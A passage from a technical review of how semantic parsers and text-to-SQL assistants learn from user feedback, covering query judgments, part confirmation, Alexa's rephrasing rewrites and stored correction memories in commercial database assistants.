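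Lawrence's error counts are similarly inconclusive about omissions. Errors in a query's structure, which include a missing compass direction, fell from 70 to 38 with the simulated log but stayed at 70 with the human log. This is consistent with users overlooking what a query leaves out. But the human log also reduced tag errors less than the simulated log did, by 4% compared with 18%. At the same ratio between the two logs, the human log would have removed only about seven structural errors.

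### What the correct answers would have added

Lawrence also trained the same original parser on the correct answers to the logged questions. This raised its score by 12.00 points, compared with 6.96 from the simulated judgments.

For each question, this method runs up to ten of the parser's most probable queries and compares their answers with the correct one. It then picks the most probable query that gives the right answer and the most probable one that gives a wrong answer. Training raises the probability of tokens that appear only in the right query and lowers it for those that appear only in the wrong one. For a question like the florist one, it would make `shop` and `florist` more likely and `landuse` and `retail` less likely, and leave the shared tokens alone. The method can teach the parser which tag to use if one of the ten queries contains it.

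Lowering the probability of wrong queries was useful in itself. In a related method that samples ten queries per question, changing the reward for a wrong answer from 0 to −1 increased the gain from 6.15 to 8.48 points. None of the objectives that Lawrence and Riezler used with human marks directly lowers the probability of wrong queries.

As in the Geoquery experiment, the correct answers came from running gold queries. Lawrence calls collecting answers by hand "outright infeasible" for this database and recommends learning from logs when correct queries and answers are too expensive. Judgments are cheap to collect, but they improve a parser less than gold queries do. The 995 human judgments added one point. A similar parser trained on 16,172 gold queries scored 80.36 on a different test set drawn from the corpus, an average gain of about 1.6 points per additional thousand gold queries.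 The first thousand probably add more.

### From corpus questions to people's own

The nine users judged questions from the corpus instead of their own, so they had to guess what "capacity Charging stations in Bordeaux" meant, whereas someone who had typed it would know. On the other hand, they had agreed to fill in forms that required a mark on every line, and people who only want to find a florist may not bother to do that.

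Lawrence and Riezler suggested giving users a better reason to take part. If a user marks a line wrong, the system could show the parser's most probable query without that line, along with its answer. The florist user might then see `shop : florist` and approve it, which would give the parser the correct tag as well as her "No" to the wrong one. Staniek and Riezler (2021), in *Error-Aware Interactive Semantic Parsing of OpenStreetMap*, reduced the work further by detecting where the parser was uncertain and generating a question about only that part. This raised the parser's score by 1.2 points from 90.26.

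Language models could also replace the fixed statements with ordinary sentences. *OsmT* (2025) describes a model that translates questions into Overpass queries and Overpass queries into explanations. An explanation would be easier to read than a list of tags, but the model might describe the query incorrectly and lead the user to approve something the query doesn't do. The 2018 form avoids this risk because a program copies each line from the query by fixed rules.

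The corpus did not represent well what people ask. Will found that its training and test questions were extremely similar and that its templates offered little variety in wording. When people typed their own questions, a parser trained on NLmaps v2 wrote exactly the right query only 5.2% of the time. The gains that Lawrence and Riezler measured may therefore be a poor indication of how much a parser would improve for real users.

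Will responded by collecting corrections instead of relying on judgments. Twelve paid annotators, recruited mainly through OpenStreetMap forums, asked their own questions and corrected the parser's query whenever it was wrong. They completed a tutorial first and had tools to help them find the right tags. They produced 3,773 questions with correct queries. A parser trained on an improved version of the corpus got 28.9% of the test questions from this collection exactly right, and further training on the annotators' queries raised its score to 58.8%.

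## Judging the answer or judging the query: WikiSQL and web tables

Lawrence and Riezler asked users about the query because they could not expect anyone to check the answer. With smaller databases, users can sometimes judge either. Two experiments suggest that a parser learns more from judgments of what the query means than from judgments of answers, even when the latter contain no mistakes.

### Six ways to learn from the same questions

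Yao and colleagues made the comparison on WikiSQL, a collection of questions about Wikipedia tables with a gold query for each. Each query is simple. It picks a column, may apply a function such as a count, and filters the rows. The parser, SQLova, fills in these parts one at a time.

The parser first trained on 1%, 5% or 10% of the 56,355 training pairs (564, 2,818 or 5,636). The remaining questions then arrived in random order, as if from users, and the parser retrained after every 1,000. Yao and colleagues compared several ways of turning those questions into training data. Their conference slides also include a self-training parser, which gets no human feedback.

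| Method | What joins the training set |
|---|---|
| Full expert annotation | The gold query for every question |
| Answer approval | The parser's query if its answer is right, otherwise nothing |
| Answer approval plus expert | The parser's query if its answer is right, otherwise the gold query |
| Part confirmation | The parser's confident choices, and the user's choices where the parser was unsure |
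| Perfect part confirmation | The same, but the system always knows which choices are wrong |
| Self-training | The parser's own predictions |

The second method resembles Clarke and colleagues' aggressive algorithm, and the third resembles Iyer and colleagues' loop with the hired programmer. A program with access to the gold queries simulated both the user and the expert, so neither made mistakes.

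### How part confirmation works

One question is "How many schools or teams had jalen rose?", about a table of basketball players. The correct query counts the entries under "School/Club Team" in rows where "Player" is Jalen Rose. The parser correctly chooses to count "School/Club Team" entries but then chooses that column to filter on as well. It gives this second choice a probability below 0.95, so the system asks the user whether the column matters as a condition. The user says no and picks "Player" from a short list. The parser continues from the corrected query, and the database returns 1.

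Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a,w)\in D} w\,\log \pi(a\mid s)$$

where $D$ is all the data collected so far, $s$ is a question together with the query up to that point, $a$ is the next choice, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the parser gives it. The weight $w$ is 1 if the parser was confident or the user confirmed or picked the choice. It is 0 if the user rejected every option.

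This is close to the token-level objective that Lawrence and Riezler used for map queries, but the user's pick supplies the right choice instead of only removing the wrong one. The parser also makes its later choices from the corrected beginning, so it doesn't learn to continue from a mistake the user has caught. Yao and colleagues tried giving negative weights to choices that users rejected without finding a replacement, but this disrupted training.

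Nobody checks the parser's confident choices, so part confirmation has its own source of bad training data. Yao and colleagues derive a limit on the damage:

$$J \;\le\; T\Big[\epsilon_N + \frac{2T\,\ell_{\max}}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i\Big] + O(1)$$

$J$ is the expected number of wrong choices per query, counting each choice as if all earlier choices were correct. $T$ is the number of choices in a query, $N$ the number of training rounds, and $\ell_{\max}$ the largest loss on a single choice, which is at most 1. $\epsilon_N$ is the average error that even the best parser of this type would have. The important term is $e_i$, the chance in round $i$ that the parser is both confident and wrong about a choice. Only such a choice can take the parser off the correct path without triggering a question, and the chance of this over $T$ choices is at most $Te_i$.

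With full annotation, the limit has only a term like $T\epsilon_N$. If a query has five choices and $e_i$ averages 1%, part confirmation could add at most $2 \times 5^2 \times 0.01 = 0.5$ wrong choices per query. The actual loss was much smaller than this worst case. The proof also assumes that users answer correctly and that training converges in a way that nobody has proved for neural networks.

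### Results on WikiSQL

From the 10% start, part confirmation produced a parser whose queries matched the gold query on 77.6% of test questions, compared with 76.1% from the 5% start and 79.4% with full expert annotation. For most questions, the system asked the user at most one thing.

Answer approval did worse than part confirmation, whether the two were compared after the same number of questions or with the same amount of annotation. Yao and colleagues plot the accuracy of answer approval but don't give the exact numbers.

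The comparison by amount of annotation is unfair to answer approval. Yao and colleagues counted each confirmation as one annotation, but counted approving an answer as if the user had checked every slot of the query. For the Jalen Rose question, one click would count as five annotations. They justify this by assuming that an answer is generally as hard to check as the query. The comparison by number of questions doesn't depend on this assumption, so it is better evidence.

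From the 1% start, every method that relied on users fell far behind full annotation. Answer approval had particularly little to learn from, because most of the parser's queries were wrong and it discarded them. Its training runs therefore took about 10 days instead of 15.

### Why correct judgments produced wrong training data

Yao and colleagues attribute the weakness of answer approval mainly to spurious queries. Jalen Rose has only one row in the table, so the answer to the question is 1. The parser would also get 1 if it counted his positions instead of his schools, or if it added a condition that his nationality be "United States". A user who knows that the answer is 1 will approve either query. The parser then trains on a query with the wrong column or a condition that isn't in the question, and the same mistake may give a wrong answer on another table.

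An earlier paper gives an idea of how common such queries are. Yao, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Model-based Interactive Semantic Parsing*, tested two parsers trained on all of WikiSQL and scored both their queries and their answers:

| Parser | Right answer | Query matches gold | Right answers whose query does not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLNet | 68.1% | 61.5% | 9.7% |
| SQLova | 85.3% | 79.7% | 6.6% |

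The last column is calculated from the other two. For every 1,000 questions to SQLova, a perfect judge of answers would approve about 853 queries, of which 56 would differ from the gold query. Some of those 56 may be correct, since gold queries contain errors. But the share of approved queries that differed from the gold query was higher for the weaker parser, and the parsers in the 2020 experiment started out much weaker than the fully trained SQLova.

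Bringing in an expert doesn't solve this problem, because the expert sees only questions with wrong answers, and a spurious query gives a right answer. Iyer and colleagues' loop has the same weakness.

Spurious queries may not explain the whole gap, though. With answer approval, the parser learns nothing from a question it gets wrong, while part confirmation often turns the same question into a correct example. The two methods therefore differ in whether users can correct a query, as well as in whether they judge its answer or its meaning. Testing a user who approved or rejected whole queries by their meaning would have separated these two effects, but Yao and colleagues did not do so. They also scored the parsers by whether their queries matched the gold ones, which penalises a parser for a spurious query even when the answer is right. Scoring by answers would probably have narrowed the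 gap.

### Choosing among seven explanations of web queries

The second experiment distinguishes a right answer from a right query more cleanly. *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts* (Berant, Deutch and colleagues, 2018) used WikiTableQuestions, a set of 22,033 questions about Wikipedia tables. These questions are harder than WikiSQL's, and spurious queries are a much bigger problem. For an average question, Pasupat and Liang found about 25,000 queries that returned the right answer. They grouped the queries that still gave the same answers as each other when the data changed, which left 1,237 groups per question. At most one of those groups is correct if the question has only one meaning.

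For example, one question asks for the last year in which a football team belonged to the USL A-League, and the answer is 2004. One query finds the latest year in rows where the league is "USL A-League". Another also returns 2004, but it finds the earliest year among the rows with the highest value in the "Open Cup" column.

Berant and colleagues recruited users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. For each question, users saw the parser's seven most probable queries, each explained in a stilted English sentence with the relevant cells highlighted in the table. The explanation of the correct USL query begins "maximum value in column Year" and then gives the condition on the league. Users marked the correct query, or "None".

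To collect training data, Berant and colleagues showed each question to three users and kept a query only if at least two marked it correct. This gave them 2,068 labelled questions. They trained on 1,650, tested on the other 418, and averaged the results over three such splits.

| Training questions | Questions with user labels | Correct queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,650 | 0 | 41.8% |
| 1,650 | 1,650 | 49.8% |
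| 11,000 | 0 | 49.5% |
| 11,000 | 1,650 | 51.6% |

The 41.8% baseline was trained on as many questions as the parser that scored 49.8%, with the correct answer to each. The two differed only in their training objective. The baseline maximised the total probability of all candidate queries that returned the right answer, while the other parser maximised the total probability of the queries that users had marked. If a parser gives the correct USL query a probability of 0.3 and the "Open Cup" query 0.2, training on the answer pushes these towards 0.6 and 0.4, while training on the users' labels pushes them towards 1 and 0.

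A program can test every candidate against a known answer, so the baseline was stronger than a parser trained on clicks would have been, but it still lost by eight points. The 1,650 labels also helped about as much as correct answers to 11,000 questions.

However, the eight-point gain probably overstates the value of the labels. The parser that proposed the seven candidates had already trained on the answers in the larger question set, so the new parser learned some of that information through the candidates, while the baseline had only 1,650 answers. When both parsers had 11,000 questions, the gain was 2.1 points, or about nine of the 418 test questions. But only 15% of the training questions had labels in that comparison, so more labels might have increased the gain.

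Another weakness is that the test labels came from the same kind of users and the same explanations as the training labels. If an explanation consistently misled users, the parser would have scored better for learning their mistake. The test also left out every question for which users could not agree on a correct query among the seven, so 49.8% is not the parser's accuracy on web questions in general.

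In *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering*, Yih, Richardson and colleagues (2016) also got better results by training on labelled queries instead of answers, with a gain of five points. Berant and colleagues note that this work relied on labellers who knew a query language.

### How far agreement between users helps

Individual users in Berant and colleagues' study judged about 78% of questions correctly. If three users make mistakes independently, at least two will be right $0.784^3 + 3 \times 0.784^2 \times 0.216 \approx 88\%$ of the time. Not all of the remaining 12% would become bad labels, because a bad label requires two users to choose the same wrong query.

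However, real mistakes are not independent. Requiring agreement removes careless clicks, but it doesn't help if the question is ambiguous or the explanation of a wrong query sounds right to everyone.

A deployed system also can't easily get three opinions, because only one person asked the question. Anyone else would want payment and have to guess what the question meant. Yao and colleagues saw the effect of this guessing in 2019, when they tried part confirmation with graduate students who knew little SQL. On 100 WikiSQL questions, simulated users raised the share of matching queries from 83% to 92%, but the students raised it only to 83.7%, and their share of right answers fell from 89% to 88%. When the students could first see the table's contents and the gold query, they raised the share of matching queries to 90.7%. People who ask their own questions would already know what they meant,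 so they might do better than 83.7%, but Yao and colleagues did not test this.

### The cost of judging meaning

Asking users about meaning takes longer than having them click "right" under an answer. Berant and colleagues' users took an average of 16.2 minutes for 20 questions, or about 49 seconds each, with seven explanations to consider per question. Without the highlighted cells, they took 74 seconds per question. Even with highlighting, three users would spend almost two and a half minutes in total on each question. Few people would consider seven explanations for every question they put to a database.

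But the time users spend choosing a query also gets them a better answer. In a separate test, the parser's first choice was correct for 37.1% of questions. Using the query that the user chose, or the parser's first choice if the user rejected all seven, raised this to 48.7%. Part confirmation takes even less of the user's time because the system asks only when it is unsure, and it asks less often as the parser improves. Judging an answer with a click is quick only if the user doesn't check the answer, and checking a count over thousands of rows could take far longer than 49 seconds.

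A more serious objection is that users judge the explanation of a query rather than the query itself. Both experiments used fixed rules to turn queries into words, as the map forms did, but such rules can leave out a condition. For example, one question in the Spider collection asks for the names of all candidates, and its gold query links a table of candidates to a table of people. A second parser that Yao and colleagues tested converts this query to an internal form that refers only to people's names, so a system that builds its questions from that form can't ask about candidates. Yao and colleagues removed 1,044 training pairs in which this conversion changed the query.

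An accurate explanation can still be hard to judge. Berant and colleagues point out that "more than 4" and "at least 5 and also less than 17" can highlight the same cells, so the user has to read the sentences. Zhong and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect non-experts to recognise a complex query from a paraphrase. For example, their query for students with both a cat and a dog wrongly matches first names, but an accurate description of it would sound right to most people.

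WikiSQL queries have a few slots that are easy to ask about one at a time, so the WikiSQL result may not extend to more complex queries. On Spider, whose queries are more complex, part confirmation fell further behind full annotation, even with simulated users who understood every question. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the weak starting parser and the queries' complexity. The parser also tended to be overconfident, so they raised the confidence threshold for asking users to 0.995. They could not test answer approval on Spider because the parser's queries left out specific values, such as names, and so could not run.

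### Asking about answers on a smaller table

Users can also judge answers without being fooled by coincidence if the system chooses a table on which the candidate queries disagree. Suppose the parser is unsure about the tutor's question, "How many students have a GPA higher than 3.5?" The system could show her this invented table:

| name | subject | gpa |
|---|---|---|
| Lena | Physics | 3.4 |
| Max | Physics | 3.5 |
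| Noor | Physics | 3.6 |

The gold query returns 1, the query with `>=` returns 2, and the query that counts physics students returns 3. The tutor can work out the right answer by eye, and her choice of answer identifies the query, so she doesn't have to read the query or an explanation of it.

Pasupat and Liang tried this with crowd workers, who answered each question on altered versions of its table. The workers' answers eliminated 92.1% of the spurious queries. But they also eliminated every candidate for 11.3% of questions, and the correct queries for another 9%, because of mistakes, inconsistent data and different readings of the question. At least two workers had agreed on the answer to each of these questions for the original table.

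Zhong and colleagues made the method more tolerant of mistakes. Instead of discarding a query after one contrary answer, they lower its probability:

$$p(s\mid r) \;\propto\; p(s)\,p(r\mid s)$$

Here $p(s)$ is the parser's probability for query $s$, and $p(r\mid s)$ is the chance that a person would give response $r$ if $s$ were correct. They initially assumed that people answer correctly 70% of the time and otherwise pick an option at random. Say the parser gives the gold query a probability of 0.3, and the tutor chooses among 1, 2, 3 and "none of the above". She would choose 1 with probability $0.7 + 0.3/4 = 0.775$ if the gold query were correct, and 0.075 if it were not. Choosing 1 therefore raises the gold query's probability from 30% to

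$$\frac{0.3\times0.775}{0.3\times0.775+0.7\times0.075} \approx 82\%$$

If a second person independently chose 1, it would rise to about 98%. Zhong and colleagues later estimated each person's reliability from how often that person agreed with others and with the parser, so a careless person's answers counted for less.

In simulations on Spider with perfect judges, choosing the right answer on the original databases identified the correct query for 86% of questions. Small invented databases raised this to 91%, using about 10 rows per question instead of more than 33,000. In a test with 11 students who had never used SQL, the method selected the correct query for 75% of questions, compared with 59% for the parser alone.

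Zhong and colleagues did not retrain a parser on these choices, so the benefit for learning is untested. Some of the students who did the work found it boring and said they would not do it again. A tutor who wants to know how many of her own students have a high average has even less reason to answer questions about invented students.

Researchers have also tried to filter out spurious queries without asking users anything more. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (2023) starts from a pool of queries that return the right answer and discards those whose results differ most from the rest. Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021), in *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, favour queries that translate the same phrase the same way across related questions. Together with a redesigned query language, this beat the best earlier result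 on a set of statements about images by 10 points. After a user approves an answer, a deployed system could search for other queries that return it and apply either method, but neither would help if the approved answer was wrong.

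## Storing corrections outside the parser: voice assistants and database assistants

Every learning method described so far changes the parser's weights. An operator can instead leave the weights alone and keep what users have taught the system in a separate store, which the system searches for each new question. The store may hold rewritten questions, questions paired with their queries, or hints in ordinary language. This approach suits large language models, which are expensive to retrain and often belong to another company. Amazon was already using it with its voice assistant, Alexa, in 2019.

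### How Alexa learns from rephrased requests

Alexa turns speech into text, and a parser turns the text into a command. Suppose someone asks for the band Imagine Dragons, but the speech recogniser produces "play maj and dragons". Alexa replies that it can't find the artist. Some users give up, some ask for pop music instead, and some repeat the request more clearly and get their band.

*Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2019) uses people's successful rephrasings to help other users. The system stores a rule that replaces "play maj and dragons" with "play imagine dragons" before the text reaches the parser. The rules can also fix the parser's own failures. For example, the parser couldn't handle "don't ever play that song again", so a rule replaces it with "thumbs down this song", which the parser could handle.

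To find these rules, a program splits three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers into sessions, in which each request comes within 45 seconds of the one before. A session counts as a failure if it ends with the user telling Alexa to stop, or giving up after Alexa fails to carry out a request. Every other session counts as a success.

The program then treats the sessions as a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each step depends only on the current state. The states are requests, grouped by how the parser interprets them. Success and failure are "absorbing" states, which means that a session ends when it reaches one. Here is an invented example, with each row showing what happens after a request:

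| Request | "maj and dragons" again | "imagine dragons" | "pop music" | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "maj and dragons" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| "imagine dragons" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "pop music" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

For an original request $s$, the program gives each possible replacement $t$ the score

$$\Phi(t) = N_{s,t}\; r^+_t, \qquad N = I + Q + Q^2 + \dots = (I-Q)^{-1}$$

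$Q$ holds the probabilities of moving from one request to another, and $I$ is the identity matrix. $N_{s,t}$ is the average number of times a session starting with $s$ reaches $t$, and $r^+_t$ is the probability that $t$ leads directly to success. The product $N_{s,t}\,r^+_t$ is the probability that a session starting with $s$ ends successfully at $t$.

In the example, users make the failed request $1/(1-0.1) \approx 1.11$ times on average. They reach "imagine dragons" $1.11 \times 0.5 \approx 0.56$ times, so it scores $0.56 \times 0.9 = 0.50$. "Pop music" scores 0.09 and the original request scores 0, so the program stores the rewrite to "imagine dragons". If the original request had scored highest, the program would have left the request unchanged.

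The program repeats this every day. A separate check compares how often requests go wrong with and without each rewrite, and blocks any rewrite that does significantly worse.

Annotators judged 93.4% of 5,679 rewrites to be accurate. In a live test lasting more than two weeks, the rewrites reduced the rate of failed requests by over 30%, although a trained model, not the users, classified requests as failed. Three months after release, 11.8 rewrites significantly improved users' experience for every one that significantly worsened it, so about 8% of the rewrites with a significant effect were harmful.

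One bad rewrite turned "play carter five by lil wayne" into a request for "carter four". Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that such errors arise when a request fails for a while and users settle for something similar. The Markov chain can't distinguish a user who rephrases a request from one who changes their mind.

### How rephrasing differs from an approval click

A rephrasing gives the system a replacement for the failed request, whereas a "wrong" click only rejects the output. Rephrasing also requires no extra effort from the user. Kreutzer and colleagues recommend unobtrusive signals of this kind, such as whether a user corrects an output or copies it unchanged, but warn that such signals can be noisy.

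The main weakness of Alexa's approach is counting a user's silence as success. This is reasonable for music, because most people notice when the wrong song starts. But the tutor who gets 4 instead of 3 sees nothing wrong and doesn't rephrase her question, so a log like Alexa's would record a success, as it would for every unnoticed error. An approval prompt would record a false approval only if she clicked "right", and she might not click at all.

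Alexa's main protection against mistaken corrections is its large number of users. It adopts a rewrite only if a minimum number of customers and interactions support it, so one person's mistake can't create a rule. A university department's database may never have enough people asking the same question for this to work.

### Rewrites that spoil their own evidence

Once a rewrite is live, it changes the logs that the program learns from. Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*, give the example of "play theme", which Alexa learned to rewrite as "play team by lorde". Users who said "play theme" then got the right song, so the original request began to look successful. The program dropped the rewrite, the request started failing again, and the cycle repeated.

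Adding the rewrite to the session as if the user had said it causes a different problem. Suppose Alexa wrongly changes "play la da dee" to "play lady". The failures that follow make the original request look like one that fails, even though it worked before Alexa changed it.

Their solution is to compare sessions in which Alexa applied a rewrite with sessions in which it didn't. Let $p_W$ be the success rate with the rewrite and $p_X$ the rate without it. The model estimates the probability that the rewrite helps, $\alpha = P(p_W > p_X)$, and uses it to set the weight of the path that ignores the rewrite:

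$$\gamma = 1 - \alpha\cdot\alpha^{\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ measures, from 0 to 1, how similar the user's next request is to the rewrite. A very similar request suggests that the user is still trying to get the same thing. With $\rho = 1$, a rewrite that probably helps ($\alpha = 0.9$) gives $\gamma = 0.19$, so the model mostly keeps it. One that probably harms ($\alpha = 0.1$) gives $\gamma = 0.99$, so the model gives it almost no weight. The comparison requires some sessions without the rewrite, as inverse propensity scoring requires a logging parser that sometimes shows other queries.

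In live tests in six languages, the new model produced 22.73% (German) to 31.22% (French) fewer failures than the old one. As both models were retrained on new feedback, the old one became less accurate and the new one more accurate.

*Personalized Query Rewriting in Conversational AI Agents* (2020) draws rewrites from a user's past requests. If she has set her "laundry room" lights to yellow before, the system can correct "landry" to "laundry" in "set the landry room to white". *An Efficient Self-Learning Framework For Interactive Spoken Dialog Systems* (2024) found rephrasings in about 15% of the interactions it analysed, but used them to retrain the speech recogniser instead of storing rewrites.

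### Storing corrected queries and lessons

Large language models can use a store more flexibly, because the operator can put stored material directly into the prompt. Cook, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning of Domain Knowledge from Human Feedback in Text-to-SQL*, built a database assistant on GPT-4o that stores what it learns each time it solves a question. In its fullest version, it keeps four kinds of material. For the tutor's question, they might look like this:

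| What the assistant stores | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| The question and its correct query | "How many students have a GPA higher than 3.5?" with the query using `gpa > 3.5` |
| A lesson from the feedback | "Higher than" excludes the boundary value |
| A subtask and its piece of SQL | Select students above a given average: `WHERE gpa > ...` |
| A fact about the database | `gpa` is a mark out of 4 |

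The simplest version stores only pairs. It converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then adds up to three stored pairs to the prompt, choosing those whose questions are closest to the new one. In the fuller versions, the model works step by step and writes its own searches of the store.

Despite the paper's title, the feedback came from a second copy of GPT-4o rather than from people. This copy played the expert and had access to the gold query and expert notes about the question. It ran each attempt and, if the result was wrong, explained how to fix it, for example by using a different table. This could continue for up to 25 steps. A non-expert user who clicks "wrong" provides far less information.

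Cook and colleagues tested the assistant on questions about 11 databases from the development set of BIRD, a text-to-SQL collection. The assistant learned from half the questions for each database and then answered the other half without feedback.

| Version | Correct before learning | Correct after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs only, fixed retrieval | 34.1% | 47.0% |
| Pairs and lessons, fixed retrieval | 34.1% | 43.7% |
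| Pairs only, model writes its own searches | 32.4% | 49.4% |
| All four kinds, model writes its own searches | 32.4% | 51.3% |

Most of the improvement came from plain pairs, which an approval click can supply. The written lessons made the simple version worse and helped only when the model planned its own searches.

But approvals alone would have filled the store much more slowly, because the assistant initially got only about a third of the questions right, and a click can't supply a correct query for the others. With the simulated expert's help, it eventually solved more than 90% of the learning questions and stored the results.

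Storing a correct query also didn't guarantee that the assistant would use it. When the assistant answered the same learning questions again without feedback, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7% for the fullest version and from 92.0% to 77.4% for the simplest.

Some of the gains could also come from learning BIRD's mistakes, since Jin and colleagues found many errors in a smaller set drawn from the same questions. The simulated expert used the gold queries to teach the assistant, and the test scored answers against gold queries by the same annotators, so learning an annotator's bad habit could raise the assistant's score. Cook and colleagues did not test mistaken feedback from users, and they note that stored knowledge can become unreliable when a database's layout changes.

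Other recent systems differ mainly in how they choose what to reuse. *Memo-SQL* (2026) stores wrong queries with their corrections, then looks for past errors that resemble the query the model has just written. *MIRA* (2026) checks the question, the query and the database before it applies an old repair, because a repair that suits one query can break another that is already correct. *Causal Episodic Memory for Feedback-Driven Agent Repair* (2026) also keeps failed attempts as warnings. Its feedback came from benchmark answers, and in some tests its organised memory was not reliably better than simply retrieving past cases.

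### TAHOE's written hints

*TAHOE*, from ByteDance, stores hints instead of whole past queries. Syntax hints explain the rules of a particular version of SQL, such as when to put a column name in quotation marks. Semantic hints explain what questions mean, and each has three parts:

- a trigger, which describes the questions it applies to
- a scope, which limits it to one database or one user, or allows it everywhere
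- one or more strategies, each with an example of what to do and what to avoid

For example, one database of website visits has a column called `USER_ID` that is almost always empty, so the hint for that database is to use `USER_PSEUDO_ID` instead. If two users want different things from the same wording, the system can keep both strategies under one trigger.

When a question arrives, the system filters out hints meant for other databases or users. A language model reads the remaining triggers and picks the relevant ones. It plans the query using statistics on how often each strategy has helped or harmed, then writes the SQL with all the syntax hints in the prompt.

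The hints in the experiment came from 113 questions with gold queries. For each question, the system generated several queries, compared the wrong ones with the gold query, wrote hints to prevent the errors, and tried again for up to three rounds. When some attempts were still wrong after the last round, it kept the new hints only if they had increased the number of correct attempts. This produced 11 syntax hints and 37 semantic hints.

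| Questions | Correct without hints | Correct with hints | Valid SQL without hints | Valid SQL with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 used for learning | 61.95% | 79.42% | 96.24% | 100% |
| 434 not used for learning | 56.16% | 58.06% | 90.21% | 99.14% |

The 17.47-point gain in the first row is a poor guide to performance on new questions, because the system was tested on the same 113 questions it had learned from. Of that gain, 10.39 points came from statistics on which strategies had helped, and these were also gathered from those questions.

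On new questions, the gain was only 1.90 points, and the syntax hints may explain all of it. The share of valid queries rose by almost nine points, but the share of valid queries that were correct fell from 62.3% to 58.6%. The semantic hints may still have helped, since the additional valid queries may have been for harder questions, but there is little evidence that they did.

On these questions, plain stored pairs scored 55.30%, slightly worse than no store, whereas Cook and colleagues gained about 13 points from pairs. A store helps most when people keep asking similar things. Cook and colleagues' assistant had already learned from other questions about the same databases, but the 113 learning questions here overlapped only loosely with the 434 new ones.

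The paper also describes a deployment phase in which users' judgments replace the gold queries, but does not test it because the benchmark has no users. When a user accepted a candidate query, the system would treat it as correct, compare it with a rejected query that returned a different result, and write a hint explaining the difference.

Suppose the tutor sees one candidate that returns 3 and another that returns 4. The difference might make her realise that it matters how students with exactly 3.5 are treated. But if she remembers four names on last term's honours list, she may wrongly accept 4 and reject 3. The system could then store a hint that "higher than" means `>=` and that `>` is a mistake, with both of her wrong judgments supporting it.

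The statistics on which strategies helped might not reveal the error. In the experiment, the system calculated them by comparing its queries with gold queries. If it used accepted queries instead, a strategy that reproduced the tutor's mistake would appear to have helped.

### What current database assistants do with a click

Databricks' Genie offers three responses under an answer: "Yes", "Fix it" and "Request review". None of them by itself changes how Genie answers other people's questions, and Databricks states that Genie "does not automatically learn or change its behavior in response to feedback". "Fix it" can make Genie retry the question using the user's explanation. A "Yes" may lead Genie to suggest a reusable piece of SQL, such as a filter, but a manager has to approve it before Genie can reuse it.

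Databricks' *Create and manage a Genie Agent* says that editors can save their own corrections and can also accept or reject Genie's suggestions, which are popular queries already in use in the firm.

Oracle's Select AI gained its feedback feature in September 2025, according to Oracle's *Select AI Feedback* (2025). Oracle's *Feedback* explains that positive feedback stores the query for reuse. After negative feedback, the user can describe the problem in ordinary language, and a language model revises the query and stores the new version. There is no separate approval step. When a user asks a new question, the system adds the best-matching stored entries to the prompt.

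Oracle intends this feature for the owner of an "AI profile", the settings that a group of users shares. The owner should first confirm that a corrected query suits everyone using the profile. Oracle also warns against the feature in applications where many people share the owner's database account, since the system would treat any of them as the owner. Nobody else has to check the feedback, so the safeguard depends on the right person giving it.

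Snowflake's Cortex Analyst uses a list of verified queries to guide its answers to similar questions. In October 2025, Snowflake's *Verified query suggestions (Preview)* (2025) introduced a feature that searches incoming requests for queries to add, which people then review and accept. The suggestions come from what people ask and run, so a popular question can produce one without anyone marking an answer right.

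| Assistant | What can lead to a stored query or piece of SQL | Separate approval before reuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Databricks Genie | A "Yes", an editor's correction, or a popular existing query | Yes, by an editor or manager |
| Oracle Select AI | The profile owner's approval or correction | No |
| Snowflake Cortex Analyst | Users' questions and past queries | Yes, by the person who verifies the query |

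Iyer and colleagues' academic search engine added approved queries directly to its training data. With Genie and Cortex Analyst, an expert checks a query before the assistant reuses it, which can catch queries that users approved by mistake. However, clicks alone don't improve the assistant, and someone has to find time to review the suggestions.

### Undoing a mistake, and limiting its reach

A mistake in the store is easier to undo than one in the parser's weights. An editor who finds a wrong query in the store can delete it, and it will no longer reach the model. If the parser has been trained on that query, the operator has to go back to an older copy and train again without it.

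Deleting an entry is less simple when the system has built other things from it. Snowflake's *Optimize an existing semantic view or model with verified queries* gives the example of a verified query that counts last month's active users. Cortex Analyst can use it to suggest a general filter for "active" customers. If the firm later discovers that the query defined "active" wrongly, someone has to correct the filter too. A lesson that an assistant has drawn from several conversations is even harder to trace to one mistaken user.

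Automatic correction can also be slow to respond when a popular rewrite suddenly stops working. Ponnusamy and colleagues warn that the rewrite's long record of success may keep it in use until a similar amount of negative feedback builds up. They rely on separate checks, which update more often, to limit the damage.

A store of corrections is also easier to inspect than a parser's weights. An owner can read all 48 of the hints in *TAHOE*'s experiment in an afternoon, but can't search the weights for an error such as treating "higher than" as including the boundary. Genie can show which stored query it used for an answer, so an editor who gets a complaint knows where to look. But errors can still go unnoticed, especially if the users can't read SQL. A correct entry also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, as the repeated questions in Cook and colleagues' experiment showed.

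Testing the assistant after every change to the store or the weights therefore makes sense. According to Databricks' *Test and monitor a Genie Agent*, Genie's editors can save up to 500 test questions with correct queries and rerun them at any time. *Scalable and Safe Remediation of Defective Actions in Self-Learning Conversational Systems* (2023) describes a similar safeguard that checks new versions of a voice assistant against failures customers reported. Experts have to approve each new test case, and old ones can become irrelevant.

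The effect of a single false approval depends on who shares the store and how the system searches it. In Alexa's shared store, a bad rewrite can affect millions of people, but it takes many users to create one. A mistake in a personal store affects only its owner. With Oracle's feature, one mistaken approval by the profile owner can influence answers for all users of the profile.

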